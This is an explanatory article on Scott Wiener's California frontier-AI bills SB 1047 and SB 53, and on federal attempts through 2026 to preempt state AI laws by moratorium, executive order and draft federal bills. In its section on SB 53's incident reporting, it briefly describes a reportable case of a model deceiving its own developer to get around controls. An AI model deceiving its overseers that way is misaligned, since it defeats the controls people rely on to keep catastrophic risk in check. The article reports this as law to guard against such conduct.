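# Scott Wiener, federal preemption of state AI laws and New York's RAISE Act

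## What do Scott Wiener's AI bills require, and how could Washington override them?

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote two bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models while he was a California state senator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, a year later, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Since 2025 Republicans in Congress and President Trump have tried to stop states from enforcing such laws, beginning with a ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected. Wiener has opposed those attempts. In November 2026 he was elected to Nancy Pelosi's former seat in the US House of Representatives.

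### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a statute doesn't mention it, either because nobody could obey both laws at once or because the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. They can also find that Congress has "occupied the field" by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room.

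Much depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rule. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may set a higher one. Federal rules on nutrition labels are closer to a ceiling, since a state may not demand a different label. A federal floor for AI safety would leave a stricter California law standing, while a ceiling would reduce it to the federal standard. The federal government can also forbid state rules without setting any of its own. Wiener faced that kind of preemption when he wrote California's 2018 law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission had repealed the federal protections and tried to ban state ones. A court overturned the ban, as Wiener recalled in a podcast interview with two law scholars, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

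In the same interview, Wiener conceded that Congress can regulate AI and stop states from adding any rules of their own. He called this theoretical, because Congress "has not even come close to exercising that authority". It is less settled what the Constitution forbids states from doing when Congress has not acted. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the interviewers, doubted that the doctrine applies to laws like SB 53. He and his co-host, Kevin Frazier, have disagreed about this, and Wiener said only "maybe".

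California's AI laws matter so much partly because of how many AI companies are there. Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener also holds that any company doing business in California has to follow the state's rules, wherever its offices are. A developer trains a large model once and sells the same model everywhere, and people in any state can read a safety plan posted on a public website. Rozenshtein's objection is also based on this national reach. He told Wiener that the way a company builds its next model affects Californians no more than Minnesotans, so "isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" Wiener agreed that a patchwork of fifty different regulations would not be ideal.

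### SB 1047: duties before training and a bar on dangerous releases

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, grew out of dinners and salons where people from San Francisco's AI companies told him they were worried about relying on voluntary pledges. The August 2024 text, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The 10^26 threshold derives from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

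Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run, the model and every copy still under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol with testing procedures specific enough for an outsider to check, publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full one on request.

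Before releasing a model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight; or similarly grave harms. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and testing.

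From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages and punitive damages and issued orders. A company could have defended itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and the court would have compared the quality of its protocol with those of its competitors.

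Wiener called this "light touch", saying it put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. That description fits the testing requirements better than the restriction on releasing models, because no voluntary pledge had let a state official ask a court to keep a model off the market.

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to two announcements from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024) reports slightly different tallies of 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

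In his veto message, Newsom faulted the bill for sorting models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence.

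In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted a bill that "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". This criticism has some merit, because Newsom's worry about small models pointed toward a broader law, while his worry about burdens on innovation pointed toward a narrower one. The bill he eventually signed kept the computing threshold he had criticized and dropped most of the burdens.

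### SB 53: from whistleblowers to transparency

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. According to Wiener, two of the three had opposed SB 1047. While the group worked, he introduced a small bill in February 2025 containing the two least disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. He said he would consider adding more once the group reported.

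Its final report, released in June 2025, recommended incident reporting, third-party evaluation and public disclosure of safety practices. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those ideas within weeks. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the change that mattered most to industry, which Wiener announced as "No liability." He later told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 had been a liability law and "that didn't fly". SB 53 would instead make companies disclose what they do.

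*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out amendments to the bill that added yearly outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold. By September, Wiener had dropped the audits and accepted much lower fines to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 with the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
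|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
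| Bar on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

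A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone stealing the model would need. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. Wiener has said that a company with no safety policy could say so and face the embarrassment, but the text is stricter, requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" a framework. Much of the law's force comes from the duty to comply, because a company that breaks its own published rules also breaks California law.

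Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and contact information. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office contrasts this public disclosure with the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to disclose safety plans privately to a government agency.

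Some risks arise before a new model is released, when the company uses it internally. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries stay confidential.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four categories of incident require that harm has already happened: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth can apply before any harm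 occurs. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The July draft would have counted the theft of weights even if it injured no one.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. State law already protected people who reported violations of law, and SB 53 also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The September amendments removed protection for contractors.

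Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in that class. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still thought this was too much for what might be a paperwork error. Their better argument was about which companies the law covers. The working group had advised against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model, but SB 53 adopted one anyway. The legislature partly conceded the point in the law's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

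### The clause for an equivalent federal rule

SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and which aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, even if it doesn't require reports to California. A developer that declares to the office that it will follow the designated standard complies with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates SB 53. If the federal rule later weakens, the office must withdraw the designation.

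The committee's analysts thought this could lay the groundwork for a national system of incident reporting. The clause is generous in that even non-binding federal guidance qualifies, and California would then enforce that guidance against companies that had opted in. But it does not cover the safety framework, the transparency reports or the whistleblower rules, and California decides what counts as equivalent. In effect, the state accepts a federal substitute only if it is at least as strict. This treats the federal standard as a minimum, but the clause could not stop Congress from barring stricter state rules.

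Other provisions also anticipate federal action. When the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, it must align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. Both of Wiener's bills state that they do not apply to the extent that federal law preempts them. The Supremacy Clause would produce that result anyway, but together with SB 53's severability clause, the wording helps the rest of the law survive if a court strikes down one part. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

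### Why Wiener went to Sacramento first

Wiener explained why he wanted a state law well before anyone in Congress proposed a moratorium. In a February 2024 interview, Semafor asked him whether California was about to become the de facto federal regulator. He preferred to describe the bill as "California protecting California residents", though he hoped it would set a standard for other states and eventually for the federal government. He said California had stepped in when Washington failed to act on net neutrality and data privacy.

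Wiener credited President Biden for the 2023 executive order but thought that an order "has its limits". He argued that the states had to act because nobody could be confident that strong safety standards would be binding unless Congress wrote them into law. President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. That week, in *A State’s Issue*, Wiener told Politico's California newsletter, Playbook, that the new administration did not believe in regulating the technology industry, and that if anyone was going to protect the public while promoting innovation, "it's going to have to happen at the state level".

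In 2024, Wiener argued for state law on the grounds that Congress had failed to pass a strong one, which implied that a strong federal statute would weaken the case for state law. He did not say how strong it would have to be, or that California should repeal its own law if Congress acted. Anthropic, the only frontier developer to back SB 53, made a similar argument in its letter to the legislature. It wrote that it would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". By October 2025, after the moratorium had been defeated, Wiener said more specifically that he would refuse a "watered-down ineffective law" from Congress that also preempted the states.

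## Why did Wiener oppose the ten-year moratorium, and why did the Senate strike it?

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause on AI to President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The clause would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, though legislatures could still have passed them.

### What the House text covered

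The clause applied to AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traced the clause's definition of AI to a 2020 federal statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. An automated decision system could be any process based on data analytics that produces a score or classification to influence a human decision. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thought this would reach even a city's data-based rules for choosing which buildings to inspect first.

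Republicans changed the clause before the floor vote. The new wording covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce" but exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The House passed the whole package 215 to 214 on 22 May.

States could also have kept laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI like any comparable product. A ban on deceptive advertising, for example, would still have applied to a chatbot. Haykel reviewed a sample of state laws to see which ones the moratorium would block. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's rule that developers disclose their training data would probably have been unenforceable. Texas's data privacy law and New York's limits on addictive feeds for children were in doubt. California's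 rules for its own agencies' use of AI looked safe.

SB 53 had two parts at that point. The computing cluster could have gone ahead because it regulated nobody, but the whistleblower protections were open to challenge because they covered only employees of AI developers. The transparency duties that Wiener added in July would have been most vulnerable, because the clause expressly listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI. The exception for general laws would not have helped him much either. It is hard to see how he could have written a technology-neutral version, since no ordinary product does a job comparable to a frontier model's.

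### The case for one national rule

Kevin Frazier, who later interviewed Wiener for *Scaling Laws*, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for preemption days before the clause appeared. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted about a thousand AI bills introduced in just over four months, most of them in the states. They used New York's RAISE Act, then a pending bill, to explain how costs build up. It would have required each large developer to have an outside audit every year. If several states passed their own versions, a company would have to hire different auditors to measure different things. Courts in each state would also have to decide what terms like "reasonable care" mean in training a model. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than startups or open-source developers.

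Some Democrats also worried about a patchwork of state rules. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in 2024, he warned that such a patchwork would deter competition and asked Congress for a national approach.

Frazier and Thierer also argued that states should not be the ones to decide. Many leading models come from California, so SB 1047 would have let one legislature dictate how companies develop AI across the country. The framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent this, they wrote, even if Congress then acts slowly. They added that any delay would help China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in May, telling the Senate that a patchwork of state laws would "significantly impair our ability to do what we need to do".

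Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a more political reason for acting early. He blamed state legislatures for blocking a federal privacy law the year before, saying they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks". A moratorium would stop states from building AI frameworks they would later defend against Congress.

The number of bills makes the patchwork look worse than it was. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that some of the thousand bills only set up studies or promoted AI use, and most never become law. Stanford researchers counted 131 AI laws enacted in 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only Colorado had passed a sweeping law, that other states had declined to follow it, and that Colorado's leaders were considering revisions. Its researchers judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now".

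But they also thought that the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, which is a national industry and the subject of both of Wiener's bills. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger against SB 1047 and SB 53 than against most of the laws the moratorium would have suspended. The argument about China is harder to assess, because Frazier and Thierer do not estimate how much complying with state laws would cost or how much delay it would cause.

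### Wiener's objections and the letter of 20 May

Wiener called the proposal "truly gross" in a social media post quoted on 16 May in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). He wrote that "Congress is incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public" but quite capable of banning the states from acting.

Four days later he joined 34 other members of the California Legislature (2025), from both parties, in a letter to the leaders of the US House. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, signed first. The legislators wrote that "artificial intelligence" is as broad a term as "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. They argued that a ban on regulating any AI would stop states from dealing with deepfake nude images of schoolchildren, or with chatbots that pose as doctors or encourage children to harm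 themselves.

The legislators were responding to the committee's text. Before the floor vote, Republicans added an exemption for criminal penalties, which met part of this objection. A state could still have prosecuted someone for making sexual images of a child with AI, but it might not have been able to let the victim sue under an AI-specific law or require safeguards from the company that made the tool. The Senate's first draft dropped the exemption, so the objection applied in full again. Wiener was still making it in February 2026, in a Washington speech covered by Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). He accepted that the sponsors had probably not been targeting laws against deepfake pornography, but said they had written the proposal so broadly that it would have blocked those laws anyway.

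The letter's signers also complained that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, replied that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law would still apply. They also pointed out that Congress had overridden state rules before without replacing them, as when it restricted state taxes on internet access in 1998. Goodman answered that the 1998 ban initially lasted three years and covered only taxes, while the AI moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered nearly everything.

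Existing law covers some AI harms better than others. A bank that uses AI to discriminate against borrowers is already breaking the law. But general law mostly deals with harm after it has happened, and it gives developers little reason to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe or to report a near miss. The moratorium would have left almost no regulation of the risks that Wiener's bills address.

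### Could Congress order the states not to regulate?

The letter's constitutional argument relied on *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not itself ban betting. The Court struck the provision down, holding that Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one, under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. The California legislators accepted that Congress could preempt state law by regulating the companies that develop and use AI. But they argued that the moratorium was "likely unconstitutional" because it ordered the states not to act without regulating those companies itself.

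Jared Riggs, a law student at Yale, gave the fullest reply in *Moratoria After Murphy*. He pointed out that the Court had anticipated this argument in *Murphy*. The Airline Deregulation Act also tells states what they "may not enact or enforce", and the Court saw no problem with it, because its effect is to give airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. Under *Murphy*, a preemption statute must give rights to private parties or place restrictions on them, however Congress words it. Riggs argued that a moratorium could likewise give companies and individuals a right not to be subject to state AI laws. He added that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because Congress failed to regulate the subject itself. Riggs still thought broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea.

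Other lawyers sided with the legislators. Goodman argued that the moratorium was not preemption because Congress had set no substantive rules on AI. She also asked what power Congress would have over a Tennessee company making AI teaching software for Tennessee schools. Hung (2026) wrote in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium seemed to strain the limits of permissible preemption because it blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule.

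Riggs has the better reading of *Murphy*. The letter's argument depends heavily on the clause being phrased as an order to the states, and the Court had warned against being misled by phrasing. A judge could still have distinguished the airline statute, because the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and Congress had placed few constraints on AI developers. The legislators were too confident in writing "likely", but the question was open, and no court had to answer it.

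In their final paragraph, the Californians also recognized "the undesirability of a 'patchwork'" and supported targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI. Their dispute with Frazier and Thierer was therefore largely about what should happen before Congress acted. The Californians wanted state laws to stand until Congress had written something better, while supporters of the moratorium wanted the states to stop regulating AI first.

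### Fitting the moratorium into a budget bill

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd rule bars provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The House had placed its moratorium alongside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary condition of that spending.

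Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Under his June draft, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive the funds. The broadband program already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would add $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

Senators then argued about which money the condition covered. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved the draft and then reopened her review. On 27 June Democrats announced her decision that the condition could stand only if it applied just to the new $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Cruz had always said that it did. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would probably apply the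 condition to the whole $42.45 billion. They also warned that AI companies could use the text to challenge state laws directly in court, and that the 30 June version had fixed neither problem.

The amount of money at stake also affected the constitutional question. *Murphy* is less of an obstacle when Congress offers states money with conditions attached, because a state can refuse. But in a 2012 case that the law firm Epstein Becker Green has discussed in connection with AI preemption, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not use conditions that leave a state no real choice. States could more easily turn down a share of $500 million than the broadband funds they were already counting on.

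### The Cruz-Blackburn deal and the vote

The funding condition alarmed Republican states too. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have put his state's money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Tribune named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the moratorium's strongest Republican opponents in the Senate. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it.

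Cruz spent the last weekend of June negotiating with Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that the exemptions might not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday, 30 June, saying that the wording could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported.

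That night she and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz gave up on the compromise. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

Most of those 99 votes are weak evidence of what a senator thought of preemption. Cruz voted to strike the provision, although he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). So did Bernie Moreno and Mike Rounds, who had both argued in May that Congress, and not the states, should regulate AI. The deal had collapsed by 4 a.m., and a vote to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing. Even Blackburn did not object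 to preemption as such. She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy first, and she was willing to let those laws override state laws.

Cruz may have been too optimistic about his compromise, since Hawley, Paul and Johnson had not agreed to it. Still, the real margin was probably a few votes.

Opponents outside the Senate had made those votes hard for Cruz to win. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from a majority of the Republican governors. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal. In early June, 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states had written to Congress, as Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* reported. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association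 of Evangelicals also opposed the proposal, as did parents who blamed online products for their children's deaths.

Wiener played a small part in the moratorium's defeat. He was one of 35 signers of a letter sent to House leaders two days before the House passed the moratorium. The senators who mattered in the end were Republicans, and a Republican governor could put far more pressure on them than a San Francisco Democrat could. The moratorium's removal still mattered a great deal to him, and MultiState reported it in the same weekly issue as his expanded SB 53.

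## What has been tried since to override state AI laws, and how has Wiener responded?

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, its supporters looked for a bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass and settled on the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard.

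The provision would have had the full force of a federal statute, and the Byrd rule would not have applied because the defense bill is not a budget reconciliation bill. But the Senate normally needs 60 votes to advance the defense bill. Republicans held 53 seats, and some of them still disliked the idea of preemption. In early December, Scalise said he would look for another place to put it, and the final defense bill left it out.

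### What the December 2025 order tells agencies to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, and most of its sections direct a federal agency to act against state laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. It may argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

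The Commerce Department must review state AI laws and identify those that burden innovation. It must flag any law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs, and any law that forces developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category is the main risk to SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

States with "onerous" laws would lose access to some of the money in the broadband program that Ted Cruz had tried to use in June. The order applies to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Other agencies must check whether they can make discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing AI laws or not enforcing existing ones.

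Two independent commissions also have roles. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to consider setting national reporting and disclosure rules for AI developers, which would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is to act against state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if a state makes it replace a true answer with a false one. SB 53 does not regulate what a model tells its users, so this instruction poses little threat to it.

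Finally, the order directs two presidential advisers to recommend a preemption bill to Congress. They may not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own purchases of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommended bill, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

A draft that leaked in November had singled out SB 53 as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order does not name SB 53 and cites only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. The change gave California little protection, since SB 53 could still fall within the categories for the Commerce Department's review. Wiener had already predicted that the task force might target the law.

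### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, a president's instructions to his own officials do not override state law. Federal regulations can, but only where Congress has given the agency that issues them power over the subject.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote a few days after the signing that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC also opposes preemption on policy grounds, but the order's design supports Butler's legal claim. If the order itself preempted state laws, the attorney general would not need to persuade a judge and the White House would not need to ask Congress for a statute.

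The FCC's part looks especially weak because Congress gave the commission power over communications by wire and radio, and no statute gives it authority over how companies develop AI models. Wiener has seen this problem before with net neutrality, when a court overturned the FCC's ban on state rules and held that the commission could not preempt the states in an area it had no power to regulate.

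The funding threat has a similar flaw. Congress sets the terms of the grants it creates, and courts expect it to state any conditions clearly before a state accepts the money. Congress considered tying broadband money to AI laws in June 2025 but voted to remove the condition. A state that lost funds could point to that vote, although courts give limited weight to what Congress declined to pass.

### The interstate commerce argument

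Even without a new statute, the task force can argue that a state law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, which can limit the states when Congress has not acted. Courts almost always strike down a law that favors local businesses over outsiders. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit.

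For AI, the argument is that a company trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training or testing governs work done in Texas or Washington for customers in Ohio. Such rules from several states may clash, and the strictest end up applying to everyone.

The main difficulty is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Nearly all of that pork came from other states, whose farmers would have to rebuild their barns to keep selling in California. The Supreme Court still rejected a challenge to the ban and refused to adopt a rule that would strike down state laws simply because they change how businesses operate elsewhere.

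SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats developers in Seattle and San Francisco alike, and because so many leading developers are Californian, much of the cost falls on the state's own industry. The law also lets each company write its own safety framework. To win, the Justice Department would probably have to show real conflicts between state laws, which would be harder if other states copied California's definitions. SB 1047 would have been more vulnerable to a challenge, because a California court could have blocked a model that people elsewhere wanted to use.

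A challenge under the doctrine is still possible because the justices in *Ross* disagreed about how judges should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, and most were unwilling to abandon the *Pike* test. Rozenshtein's doubts about using the doctrine against SB 53 are well founded, but California could still lose.

The First Amendment may be the greater danger. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, against a state law that made platforms report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same complaint about having to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk. California could answer that testing procedures and incident reports are closer to the factual safety information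 that many industries already must disclose.

### What the order has achieved

The clearest confrontation so far was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI, Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

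The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without a judgment. The suits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado's leaders had been considering changes since 2025. The legal theories also remain untested.

On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's claim is modest, because any state law gives way to a valid federal rule that conflicts with it. The FTC would have to prove that such a conflict exists, and a policy statement doesn't bind a court on that question.

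On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's federal moves and mentioned no suit against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, no Commerce Department listing of either law, and no broadband money that California or New York had lost because of them. The short article may have omitted some administrative steps, but it would probably have mentioned a federal suit against the country's best-known AI safety law. The order has put SB 53 under threat for a year, with no reported effect on the law's enforcement.

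### From the White House's request to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the recommendations the order had called for, asking it to replace differing state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress has the power to set such a standard, so this was a sounder legal route than the order, but the request alone changed no law.

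The first detailed bipartisan proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, followed on 4 June. It came from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had blamed the states for blocking a federal privacy law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) put the draft at 269 pages and described twice-yearly audits of the leading developers.

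For most states, the narrower draft was a large retreat from the moratorium. It was shorter, left rules on the use of AI mostly alone, and added federal safety duties. Wiener's objection about deepfake laws would have been much weaker against it. But SB 53 regulates model development, so the draft threatened his law about as directly as the moratorium had. Its audits, however, went further than anything in SB 53.

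House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then moved the provisions on the most advanced models from the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It sets tiers of duties by developer size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

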